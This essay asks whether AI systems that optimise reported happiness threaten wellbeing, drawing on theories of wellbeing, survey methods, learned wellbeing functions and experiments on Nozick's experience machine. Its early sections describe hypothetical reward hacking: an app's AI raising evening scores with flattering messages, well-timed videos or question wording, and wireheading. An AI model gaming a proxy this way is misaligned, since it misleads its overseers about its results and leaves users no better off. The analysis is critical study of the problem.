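# Do AI Systems That Optimise Reported Happiness Threaten Wellbeing?

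## What would it mean for an AI system to optimise reported happiness?

Reported happiness is what people say, or what instruments record, about how they feel or how satisfied they are with their lives. Governments collect it through household surveys, doctors collect a version of it by asking patients to rate their pain, and companies collect it by emailing customers for a rating. An AI system optimises reported happiness when it chooses actions to raise those answers, or when its developers train it on the answers until it behaves that way.

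The section *Happiness* in the AI Safety Book, a textbook by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, points out that people procrastinate, overeat, drink and generally make choices that are bad for their own happiness. A system that was better than they are at predicting what would make them happy could help them choose. Whether it would help depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, and on how happiness ratings relate to that.

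### Theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use the word wellbeing for what is ultimately good for a person. Money doesn't count, since it is good only for what it buys. Wellbeing also differs from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to a development charity. The donation may be morally good and good for the people it reaches, but whether it was good for the giver is a separate question.

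Three theories of wellbeing dominate the debate, and a fourth matters here because surveys come close to measuring it directly. John Rawls made famous a case that shows how they differ. Suppose a brilliant Harvard mathematician, who knows all about the other lives open to her, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns and spends her life doing it. The theories differ on how well her life goes for her.

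For a hedonist, the answer depends on whether she enjoys the counting. Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes for the person living it, so what matters is her felt happiness, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant her experience is, whatever she reports about it. Jeremy Bentham, whose version is the simplest, valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration. A well-known and odd consequence is that an oyster with faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a flourishing human who lives to eighty. Some people accept this, but John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by ranking some pleasures above others in quality. Hedonism is one of the mental state theories, on which only how life feels from the inside affects wellbeing.

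According to desire theory, also called preference satisfaction, wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. The mathematician is getting what she wants, so on this theory she is doing well whether or not she enjoys herself. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, but in this example the mathematician does know them. Economists adopted the theory because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed.

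Objective list theorists think she is missing out. They hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them, and a life of counting grass seems to contain little of these. Critics find this élitist. Some philosophers partly agree with the critics and say that the goods on the list benefit a person only when she wants or enjoys them.

Life satisfaction theory gives the most weight to the mathematician's own verdict. The philosopher L. W. Sumner defended a version of it in 1996. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, and on this theory, if the mathematician approves of her life, her approval is what makes it good. Her approval may not match her enjoyment. She might enjoy her time on the lawns but think it a waste, or find it tedious but be proud of it.

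For most people most of the time, the four theories largely agree, because good friends, decent health and absorbing work count as good on all of them. The theories disagree in strange cases, which matter here because a system searching hard for ways to raise one number may well find them.

### Measuring happiness

Surveys measure life satisfaction with a more or less standard question. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), part of its guidelines for national statistics offices, words it as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". According to the notes for interviewers, the question is meant to capture a considered judgement rather than the respondent's mood at that moment.

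The World Happiness Report ranks countries using a different single question, the Cantril Ladder. As Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* describes it, respondents picture a ladder with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at the bottom, then place themselves on it. So the happiness ranking actually reflects how people judge their lives. Psychologists often prefer the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which uses five statements about one's life instead of a single question. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, giving a total between 5 and 35.

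Measuring feelings requires different methods. The OECD's module on feelings asks people to rate how happy, worried, calm and sad they felt yesterday, from 0 (did not feel it "at all") to 10 (felt it "all of the time"). It asks about pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately because a person can have plenty of both in one day. Because yesterday may have been an unusual day, the OECD advises against using this module in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. Experience sampling further shortens the delay between feeling and answer by using a phone to prompt people at intervals through the day to record how they feel at that moment. It probably comes closest of the common methods to measuring felt happiness, but it is demanding for participants.

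People also rate products and conversations, for example by giving stars to a purchase or a thumbs-up to a chatbot's answer. These ratings are plentiful, cheap to collect and available within seconds, so they are well suited to training AI systems. They are also the weakest evidence of how well someone's life is going. A thumbs-up records what someone thought of an answer just after reading it, and the answer may have been bad advice.

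Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, concede that feelings have no units and that nobody can check them directly, but they test whether reported feelings predict what people do next. Using surveys that followed people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia over two decades or more, they looked at whether someone's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they moved, separated, changed job or went into hospital the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single satisfaction number predicted the outcome better than a set of economic and social variables, including income, education and employment status. The margins were mostly small. For moving house in Germany, the model with the satisfaction number explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the other variables 8.9%. It is still impressive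 that one number, which respondents more or less make up on the spot, predicts about as well as all those variables together.

This is good evidence that the answers carry information about something people act on. It's weaker evidence that a step from 6 to 7 is as large as a step from 8 to 9, or as large for one person as for another. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* reports experiments that bear more directly on that question. Researchers compared participants' direct ratings of pleasure with an intensity scale they had constructed indirectly. Among participants whose indirect scale passed a consistency test, the correlation averaged 0.80 but ranged from 0.43 to 0.92.

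Answers to happiness questions also change for reasons unrelated to people's lives. According to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), people on average give higher answers by telephone than face to face, and lower ones online, though the online gap may be small. In the same guidelines, the OECD warns survey designers not to put happiness questions straight after questions about income, employment or discrimination. Statisticians try to hold such effects constant, but an AI system optimising reported happiness could use them to raise scores.

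### Turning the score into an aim

Suppose a company runs an app that asks its users every evening how happy they were that day, from 0 to 10. The company puts an AI system in charge of the app and tells it to raise the average. One user sleeps badly. The system could help her fix her sleep, which takes weeks and might lower her answers at first. It could also tell her every evening how well she is coping, or delay the question until it has shown her a funny video. If the video raises her answers most, a system that optimises the average will show it to her, even without malice or any misunderstanding of its instructions.

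In symbols, the system chooses the action *a* for which the expected report, E[R | *a*], is highest. The user's felt happiness and her wellbeing affect this choice only to the extent that they affect R.

Training can also lead a system to optimise reported happiness, even if the system doesn't compare its options in this way. Developers have it produce many responses, collect scores for them, and adjust its parameters so that it produces high-scoring kinds of response more often. This strengthens whatever earned high scores, including habits that nobody intended or noticed.

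A reported happiness score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Many recommender systems already use proxies, often engagement and watch time, because what users value is hard to measure. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) observe in *How Would The Viewer Feel?* that these can be high while users are unhappy. Content that stirs up envy or anger, for example, holds attention well. Asking people how they feel is probably better than counting the minutes they watch. But much of the evidence that happiness answers are informative comes from surveys in which nobody was trying to raise them. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a reason not to assume that this evidence carries over to systems that optimise the answers.

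### A learned wellbeing function

An AI system can't survey everyone before each action, so it needs a way to predict their answers. The AI Safety Book describes a general-purpose wellbeing function that takes in a description of a situation and returns a number. An AI system would use these numbers to compare its available actions. The textbook's example is the trolley problem, in which a train is heading for three people and a lever would divert it onto a track where it hits one. A trained model gave −4.6 for the description ending with "I pull the lever" and −7.9 for the one ending with "I don't pull the lever". The textbook concludes that, by this function, pulling the lever increases wellbeing.

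That conclusion seems to read too much into the numbers, given where they come from. They first appeared in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The researchers paid online workers to write pairs of short scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they would be "for the person in the scenario", taking the view of a typical American. In one pair, someone bites into either an apple that turns out to be sour or a laundry detergent pod. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers threw out those that caused substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000 pairs.

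They then trained language models to give each scenario *s* a value U(*s*). For a pair in which workers had ranked *s*₁ as more pleasant than *s*₂, the training minimised

−log σ(U(*s*₁) − U(*s*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The penalty shrinks as the value of the more pleasant scenario rises further above the other's. The formula uses only the difference between the two values, so −4.6 has no meaning on its own. In the trolley case the difference is 3.3, and σ(3.3) is about 0.96, which can be read as a probability of about 96% that workers would rank pulling the lever as more pleasant.

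The model's rating reflects how pleasant the outcome is for the person holding the lever, so the deaths of the people on the tracks count only as far as they would trouble that person. The model may have absorbed something broader from its earlier training text, but the rankings did not require it to add up everyone's wellbeing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the result as "in keeping with utilitarianism", which fits the verdict but not obviously the reason for it. The same model rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than the narrator having a severe car accident. The researchers attribute this to insensitivity to scale, but training a function on one narrator's comfort would do little to make it sensitive to scale.

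It also made plainer mistakes. It gave a half-full cup 0.2 and a half-empty cup −1.7, and it scored winning $100,000 higher than winning $101,000. The model agreed with the workers on 79.5% of new pairs, and on 62.9% of a set that the researchers had filtered to be hard, where guessing would give 50%. Language models have improved greatly since 2020 and would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but a more accurate function would still predict people's rankings of pleasantness.

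Mazeika and colleagues did something similar with silent video clips, this time having workers watch the clips and rank them by pleasantness. Their best model ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly, but got the whole order right for only 44.6% of lists of three or four clips. They treat pleasantness as a measure of wellbeing and cite utilitarian philosophers in support, which comes close to assuming hedonism. They discourage using the workers' answers in deployed systems because the workers may not represent people of other cultures.

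The AI Safety Book acknowledges that no complete wellbeing function exists. Anyone building one would have to decide how to weigh the pain of studying or exercise against later happiness, how much future people count, and how much risk to accept. The book also proposes a more modest use, in which the system keeps its own goal but penalises any action whose predicted wellbeing falls below a threshold. An error in the function then lets through a bad action or blocks a harmless one. Maximising the function is riskier because it favours the situations that the function overrates.

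### From report to wellbeing

A system that raises reported happiness does people good only if the effect passes along a chain:

report → felt happiness → wellbeing

A learned function predicts people's reports of happiness instead of collecting them. Its predictions may not match what people would report, and those reports may not match how happy people are.

Reported happiness can rise while felt happiness stays the same. The user with the sleep problem may notice that a low answer brings ten minutes of advice, and start answering 8 to be left alone. Or the system may learn which wording or which hour of the evening gets the highest answers. Such failures are bad on every theory of wellbeing, including hedonism. Life satisfaction theory ties the report more closely to wellbeing, because the report is meant to express the judgement that matters, but an 8 given to avoid advice doesn't express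 that judgement.

Whether felt happiness can also rise without wellbeing rising depends on the theory of wellbeing. According to hedonism it can't, as long as one counts the pleasure and pain of the whole life and not just of this evening, but according to the other theories it can. Philosophers argue about this mostly through the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imagined device that gives people any experiences they want, indistinguishable from real ones. AI researchers worry about wireheading, which means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain or the signal instead of improving what normally causes it. Better surveys might show that a system had gamed its evening question, but they could not settle whether a person it had made truly and lastingly happy by such means was well off.

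AI systems could aim to give people what they want, rather than to make them feel good. This respects what the mathematician on her lawn wants, and choices are easier to observe than pleasures. But a system may be able to change what people want. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure, costs nothing and never runs out. Anyone who takes it wakes each morning with a very strong desire for more, and suffers badly without it. On a desire theory that simply adds up satisfied desires, starting on the drug makes a person's life go better, because each morning they have another strong desire and can satisfy it.

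## Does refusing the experience machine show that happiness is not all that matters?

If hedonism is true, a system that made people lastingly happy by artificial means would be doing them good. The best-known argument against hedonism starts from the claim that most of us would refuse such an offer. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and for about thirty-five years most philosophers thought it had more or less settled the matter. Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher who defends hedonism, says in the New Statesman (2025) that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish." Around 2010, researchers began to test how people respond to the offer and why, and the argument now looks much weaker.

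### The offer

In Nozick's 1974 version, "superduper neuropsychologists" can stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life, coming out every two years. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside for their sake, and Nozick sets aside the question of who would service the machines.

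The two-year spells turned out to be a distraction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a 2014 study in which the philosopher Dan Weijers tested this version. Of the people who refused, 9% said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing. A hedonist can accept that reason, because the gloom of those breaks counts against life in the machine, but it has nothing to do with whether reality matters.

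In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick instead asks whether you would enter the machine once, for the rest of your life. Friendly beings from another galaxy now provide the machines. You can plan your experiences using a library of suggestions drawn from biographies, and add some randomness if you like uncertainty. You won't remember plugging in, so knowing that a machine produces your pleasures can't spoil them.

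Readers also have to assume that the machine never breaks down and can simulate anything, including the pleasure of loving someone and being loved. They should compare it with an average life, since someone in constant pain might sensibly plug in under almost any theory of wellbeing. They should also set aside doubts about whether anyone can know that the ordinary world is real.

Nozick thought we would refuse for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone floating in a tank isn't brave, kind or witty. Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". And we want contact with reality, so that our beliefs and feelings are about what is there and our actions change it.

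### From a refusal to a refutation

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, puts the objection in three lines:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. So hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, and a simple hedonist would find line 2 hard to deny. Hawkins observes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (2016) that an extremely pleasant real life might match a life in the machine, but the machine is far more dependable. She adds that the objection, if it succeeds, refutes every mental state theory. If someone thinks serenity or fascination matters more than pleasure, the machine could produce those instead.

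That leaves line 1. The quickest argument for it is a bad one, because it infers that something is valuable from the fact that people value it. The reasoning is that the vast majority of reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, so reality is good for people in itself, and plugging in would deprive them of something that no amount of pleasure replaces. But most people value wealth, to take the encyclopedia's example, and someone who doesn't care about wealth isn't necessarily making a mistake. Hedonists can also agree that people want many things besides happiness, since hedonism is a theory about what is good for people, not about what they want.

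A better version treats people's preferences as evidence, much as a doctor treats symptoms, and looks for whatever would best explain them. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out the first two steps below, and the encyclopedia supplies the third:

1. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality to the machine.
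2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people for its own sake is that it is good for them in itself.
4. So hedonism is probably false.

The conclusion of this version is only probable, and the argument doesn't assume that a majority can make something valuable. It is also much easier to challenge with data, because a better explanation at step 2 or step 3 would defeat it.

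Most of the experiments concern steps 1 and 2, though step 3 is arguably just as doubtful. Hawkins says she would refuse the machine because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves. Being told they would be fine would not comfort her much. She leans against hedonism herself, but she admits that she would want to know even if knowing were not good for her. If many people are like her, reality can matter to them for its own sake, but we can't infer much about their wellbeing from that.

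According to Bramble, Nozick never meant to argue from what people want. Nozick wrote that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it" and that this is why we desire it. On this reading, his only purpose in asking whether you would plug in is to get you to see that doing so wouldn't be best for you. (The philosopher Fred Feldman doubts that the 1974 passage is about wellbeing at all, since Nozick writes there about what "matters to us".) Bramble's reading defends Nozick against the charge that he confuses what people value with what is valuable, but the experiments can still count against his argument. If line 1 rests on an intuition, it matters whether people share the intuition and whether something irrelevant causes it. Several of the experiments also ask people directly what would be best.

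### Why people refuse

In his 2014 study, Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 people and asked for the reasons behind their choices. He found that 84% would refuse. According to the encyclopedia, 34% of those who refused showed imaginative resistance, meaning they rejected part of the story. For example, they worried that the machine would malfunction or that it wouldn't be as enjoyable as promised.

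If we exclude that third of refusals and keep everyone who accepted, about 78% of the remaining people still refuse, so the mistakes people admit to can't explain most of the result. Weijers attributed another 10% of refusals to overactive imagination, because those people had called the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia reasonably objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

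Mistakes that people don't admit to are harder to rule out. Hewitt (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, argues that telling readers something is irrelevant doesn't always stop it from affecting their intuitions, so the author has to fill in the details that would make it irrelevant. Plenty of people avoid the dentist even when they know going would spare them pain later, and the thought of lying down in the tank may put people off in a similar way. A refusal of that kind comes from wanting to avoid something unpleasant, so it is hardly an argument against hedonism.

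Moral worries may also lead people to refuse the machine. Some of Weijers's participants said that they couldn't plug in because they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick had tried to remove this reason by letting everyone plug in. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) suggests that Nozick's attempt backfired, because readers may imagine pushing their whole family into machines. The worry affects trained moral philosophers too. Even a utilitarian who thinks that only happiness matters morally would normally have to stay outside, where they could make more than one person happy. Bramble replies that most commentators think we can distinguish what is best for a person from what that person ought to do. Perhaps we can when we are careful, but people filling in a questionnaire may not.

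In a later survey, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 American online workers whether it would be best for them, considering only themselves, to accept a permanent place in an experience machine. The instructions told them to assume that the machine worked perfectly and to ignore the effects on family, friends and society. Of these participants, 42% said they should accept. Another 101 people read the same story, but were also told that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines and would be out of contact whatever the participant decided. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

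For many people, much of the appeal of reality is the people in it. Weijers concludes that reality "isn't all that good without family". That is probably right, but it helps hedonism less than it might seem. In both versions, the machine supplies copies of one's favourite people who are better company than the originals. If experience were all that mattered to the participants, it shouldn't have made much difference whether the originals were still available. An objective list theorist, who counts friendship among the things that are good for us, would expect roughly this pattern. A hedonist can answer that the participants were still thinking of how their families would feel, despite the instructions, and the survey doesn't settle which of them is right.

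The 42% is a different kind of problem for Nozick, because his argument needs the vast majority to refuse and only 58% did here. The story and the participants both differed from those of 2014, so it isn't clear why the number changed. Weijers also found that plugging in was associated with an interest in virtual reality, closed-mindedness and recent feelings of depression. He tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, which he himself called "fishing", so these are leads at most. But if interest in the technology does make people more willing to plug in, acceptance may rise as virtual reality becomes more familiar, a possibility the encyclopedia also raises, even though what is good for people presumably wouldn't change.

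### Would you leave if you were already inside?

Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one takes to be the current state of affairs, is the rival explanation that has received the most attention. Weijers describes some of the evidence for it in his 2013 paper. In one study, experimenters rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, and then offered them a free swap. Only about 10% swapped, though roughly half should have received the gift they liked less. In another study, electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of customers with an expensive, reliable supply preferred what they had, as did about 60% of those with a cheap, unreliable one. Only 6% of each group preferred the other group's supply.

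If this bias explains the refusals, people should choose the machine when the story is reversed. Adam Kolber proposed such a reversal in 1994. You learn that you have been living in an experience machine and have to decide whether to leave. Someone who values reality above pleasure should want to leave, just as they would refuse to enter.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, put four versions of this choice to students, 24 for each version. In one, the student's real life outside was as a prisoner in a maximum security prison, and in another it was as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The other two versions included little or no information about life outside.

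The encyclopedia reports a single result, that only 13% chose reality, and treats it as evidence of status quo bias. That figure matches the prison version. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) reports that 87% preferred the machine to prison, which means about three of the 24 students chose to leave. This is weak evidence of bias, because hardly anyone wants to exchange a comfortable life for a cell, and a person could value reality a great deal and still stay connected.

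In the Monaco version, half the students, twelve people, chose to stay in the machine. Life as a rich artist is real and sounds at least as pleasant as most students' lives, so both hedonists and people who value reality would seem to have reason to leave. Neither motive seems to explain why the twelve stayed. De Brigard's explanation is that people are averse to abandoning the life they have been experiencing, whether it is real or virtual. He returns to status quo bias in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also discusses people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

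Rowland objects that De Brigard only reversed the bias, since staying in the machine is now the status quo. This is a good reason not to read 50% as an unbiased measure of how many people care about reality. But it gives little reason to doubt that the bias exists, because De Brigard set out to show that people tend to favour whichever option is the status quo.

The philosopher Basil Smith made a more damaging objection in 2011, that leaving the machine means losing everyone you know. If the students stayed for that reason, they weren't choosing the familiar for its own sake, and it is odd to call them irrational. Weijers took the objection seriously in 2018 and wondered whether relationships explained most or all of De Brigard's results.

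In Weijers's own version, the Trip to Reality, the loss of relationships is even more prominent. You are at a conference on the experience machine when someone tells you that you are in one, and offers you a blue pill to visit reality and a red pill to go back and forget. Reality is similar but a little duller. Most of your friends and family are in machines or don't exist, and your father is there but isn't the person you know as Dad. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this case than in Nozick's. He argues that if these people are rational to prefer the relationships they know, this helps hedonists, because it shows that reality matters less than the life we experience. This seems too quick, because someone who goes back for the sake of their family cares about reality less than Nozick expected, but needn't think that pleasure is all that matters.

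### Choosing for a stranger

Bramble replies that even if a bias such as fear or habit explains our unwillingness to plug in, we can still ask whether it would be best for someone else to plug in if nothing would go wrong. He thinks most people would still answer no.

Weijers tested something close to this in 2014. In his story, a stranger named Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, switching back and forth without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and won't remember choosing. Readers imagine that they have tried a machine themselves and know that it feels like making one's own decisions, with struggles and even grief, but is vastly more enjoyable and varied than real life. Weijers asks them which choice would be best for Boris,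 ignoring everyone else. Because Boris is used to both lives, neither is clearly his status quo.

Of 82 people, about 55% chose the machine for Boris. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so this may not reflect a true majority. But it is well above the 16% who accepted Nozick's original offer, and it contradicts Bramble's guess about what most people would say.

Weijers also ran two intermediate versions, which show where the difference of roughly 40 points came from. Cleaning up the story, while still asking people about their own lives, added 16 points. Asking about a stranger added 12, and having the stranger already spend half his life in the machine added the last 12. Only this last change targeted status quo bias alone, although choosing for a stranger probably also reduces it, since his life isn't the chooser's own status quo. Status quo bias therefore looks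 like one cause among several. Weijers claimed too much in the earlier 2013 paper when he said that it is the best explanation of why people refuse and leaves no important part unexplained.

Rowland accepts the 55% but denies that it supports hedonism. Boris would enjoy the machine far more than reality. Someone might think that pleasure and reality are both good for him, but that pleasure matters more and this much extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism and argues that many people hold it. He cites De Brigard's students, 87% of whom chose the machine over prison but only 50% over Monaco. That comparison doesn't help him much, because hedonists would also expect more people to leave for a pleasant life than for a miserable one. But his main point doesn't depend on it, because people can give up something they still value. Someone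 who takes a better-paid job with longer hours may still value free time.

The 45% who chose reality for Boris are probably better evidence against hedonism than the 84% who refused Nozick's original machine, because they had fewer bad reasons to refuse. They were choosing for someone else, who was used to both lives, and were told to ignore everyone else's interests. They still turned down a vastly more enjoyable life for him, although some may have misread or resisted the story.

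### A pill instead of a machine

Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared responses to Nozick's machine with responses to less invasive offers, including a pill that produces pleasant experiences. According to the encyclopedia, 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill.

More people accepted the pill than the machine, perhaps because a pill seems more ordinary than a tank and electrodes. That would suggest that some people refuse the machine because of the equipment. But the pill also removes much of what Nozick objected to. It changes how people feel and leaves their perception of the world intact, so those who take it still live among real people and do real things. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, more of them should accept the pill. Both explanations predict this result, so the experiment doesn't help much in choosing between them.

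Nearly half of people still didn't choose the pill, which suggests that something besides reality matters to them. According to the encyclopedia, the issue is whether feelings are appropriate to the situation. For example, someone who took the pill before a funeral would feel cheerful there while remaining in full contact with reality. Others may have refused the pill only because they were worried about drugs.

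### Are philosophers better judges?

Most participants in these studies had no special training, so a philosopher might raise the expertise objection, which holds that their answers are weak evidence. On this view, people who have spent years on thought experiments know how to follow their rules and ignore irrelevant details. The philosopher Guido Löhr tested this in 2018 by presenting several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and laypeople.

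According to the encyclopedia's summary of his results, the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions than the laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople either resisted part of the story or imagined things that weren't in it. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the rules required this. Professional publications contain similar lapses. The encyclopedia describes Bramble as arguing that the machine can't give us the pleasures of love and friendship because artificial intelligence is too primitive in its language, expressions and gestures. Nozick stipulates that the machine can give us these pleasures, though Bramble's argument may have been a fair comment on the technology of 2016.

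We also have some reason to trust philosophers less in this case. They learned from textbooks that one should refuse the machine, usually before they could think about it for themselves. Löhr's results don't show that training never helps, but anyone who wants to give philosophers' refusals extra weight now needs some evidence that it helps here.

Smith objected that the samples were too narrow, since De Brigard had studied only philosophy students. Weijers's 2014 study was also limited to students, in philosophy and marketing. Smith also objected that the participants faced no real decision. The encyclopedia replies that the experiments were meant to check whether philosophers had read too much into a common reaction, not to find out what humanity thinks or what people would do in front of a real machine. For that purpose, calm answers to imaginary cases may even be better. This is a fair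 defence of De Brigard and Weijers, but it doesn't help Nozick. He needs step 1 of the argument to hold for reasonable people in general, and the evidence for that comes mostly from small groups in a few English-speaking countries.

One study from elsewhere found much stronger resistance. Inglis (2021), working at a Chinese university, described a machine that gives a constant heroin-like high with no virtual world, and a future in which every sentient being is attached to one. She asked whether this was a good future that we should try to achieve, and 5.3% said yes. Inglis concluded that the argument against hedonism works after all. But her question differs from Nozick's in several ways. People may have found a machine without a virtual world boring or disgusting, even though she told them it was pleasurable. They may also have answered on moral grounds, because she asked what we should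 achieve for everyone, whereas hedonism is a theory of what is good for each person. So we can't attribute the low figure to culture, and it isn't clear how far it reflects people's views about wellbeing.

### Explaining the intuition away

Suppose that, after all the corrections, many people still feel that a life in the machine isn't best. Hedonists can try to explain why we would feel this even if it were false.

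Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, defends hedonism by explaining why we feel that reality matters more than happiness. As Bramble sets out the argument, our intuitions about wellbeing tend to follow our desires, and desires grow stronger when acting on them makes us happy. Keeping track of reality usually makes us happy, because people with false beliefs about the world tend to get hurt, but chasing happiness directly usually doesn't. So over time our desire for reality strengthens and our desire for happiness weakens. Crisp gives a similar evolutionary explanation. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued accomplishment became better hunters and won food and status. We would have inherited their attitudes whether or not honesty and accomplishment are good for us in themselves.

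Bramble thinks these explanations deserve serious consideration, but he has three complaints. First, Silverstein and Crisp don't explain how wanting something for myself leads me to feel that it is good for people in general. Second, they don't say which intuitions we can still trust. Any theory of wellbeing has to start from some intuitions, and if evolution or conditioning discredits this one, it may also discredit the intuition that pleasure is good, since pleasure and pain rather obviously help keep animals alive. Third, Bramble finds it intuitive that plugging in isn't best, even though he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

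Bramble's second complaint seems the most serious. Silverstein needs a reason to treat the desire for happiness as a guide to what is good but the desire for reality as a by-product, and Bramble finds the reason Silverstein gives underdeveloped. A hedonist might answer that we know pleasure is good by feeling it, without relying on intuitions about imaginary cases. That may be true, but it would show only that pleasure is good, and hedonism also requires that nothing else is.

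### How much the refusal counts for

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that we would expect to see it if the claim were true and wouldn't expect it otherwise. For hedonism and the refusals, this comes to

odds on hedonism afterwards = odds beforehand × P(refusal | hedonism true) / P(refusal | hedonism false).

Before the experiments, many philosophers thought widespread refusal would be very unlikely if hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us, were true. We now know that most people might refuse even then, because they distrust the machine, feel bound to their families, or prefer the life they have. Suppose, for illustration, that widespread refusal has a probability of 0.6 if hedonism is true and 0.9 if it is false. Someone who initially gave hedonism a 50% chance should then lower that to 40%, so widespread refusal would be evidence against hedonism but would not refute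 it.

The same reasoning limits what hedonists can claim. Showing that biases produced much of the refusal moves the fraction towards 1, which leaves hedonism roughly as probable as it was before Nozick wrote. Weijers, a leading critic of Nozick's argument, says that hedonism still faces other objections. A small majority for Boris's machine does not prove that pleasure is all that is good for him either, since people who value both pleasure and reality could make the same choice.

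Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, argues that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't rule it out. That seems about right as an account of what refusing to plug in shows. Lin thinks a better way to use the machine is to compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, only one of which is real, instead of asking whether anyone would plug in.

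## Is an equally happy life worse if its happiness rests on illusion?

Philosophers were comparing lives that feel alike well before Lin recommended it, and the best-known example involves no machine. Shelly Kagan introduced the deceived businessman in 1994 and returned to him in *Normative Ethics* (1998). As Weijers and Nicholls retell the later version, two businessmen die believing they had everything they wanted, including a loving wife, adoring children, a successful firm and the respect of their community. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had been stealing from the firm, which was about to go bankrupt.

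Many people feel that the first man had the better life. If hedonism is true, they are mistaken, because two people who felt exactly the same pleasures and pains had equally good lives. So one pair of lives that felt the same but were not equally good would refute hedonism.

Nozick's offer can't test hedonism this directly, because someone who values reality may still accept it for the extra pleasure.

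### Three versions of the comparison

Kagan's example isolates the effect of being wrong about one's own life. It involves no technology that readers might distrust, and both men are dead, so nobody will find out the truth and suffer for it. But the deceived man's family also betrayed him, and some of our reaction may be anger at them.

Roger Crisp removed the betrayal in his 2006 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Life A is pleasant and freely chosen, and it includes courage, wit, love, writing a great novel and making scientific discoveries. Life B feels exactly the same but takes place in an experience machine. *Lopsided Lives* (2017) regards this as an improvement on Nozick's version, partly because it better avoids status quo bias. The comparison isolates contact with reality as a whole, so if A is better, we still don't know whether that is because of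 the achievements, the love or something else that B lacks.

Lin keeps the two lives but asks only how much wellbeing each contains. In Weijers and Nicholls's summary of his version, nobody cares about or depends on the person in the machine, so readers needn't worry about a neglected family. The argument is then short:

1. Life A is higher in wellbeing than life B.
2. If hedonism is true, A is not higher in wellbeing than B.
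3. So hedonism is false.

Some philosophers have tried to avoid line 2. Fred Feldman proposed forms of hedonism on which the value of a pleasure depends partly on whether the thing enjoyed is true, so the deceived man's pleasure in his family would count for less. Lin doubts that these are genuine forms of hedonism. Crisp would presumably agree, since he says in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant.

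A hedonist could also object that line 1 assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Lin replies that the premises of any valid argument can't all be true unless its conclusion is, so this alone doesn't make an argument question-begging. The argument would beg the question if people had no reason to believe line 1 unless they already rejected hedonism. But plenty of people who have never heard of hedonism seem to find line 1 obvious.

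### What people say about equally happy lives

Rowland tested this in 2017 with 81 online workers. He reused Weijers's scenario about Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine, but made Boris's two possible futures equally long and equally happy. Of the 81 workers, 73 said the real life would be best for Boris himself. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

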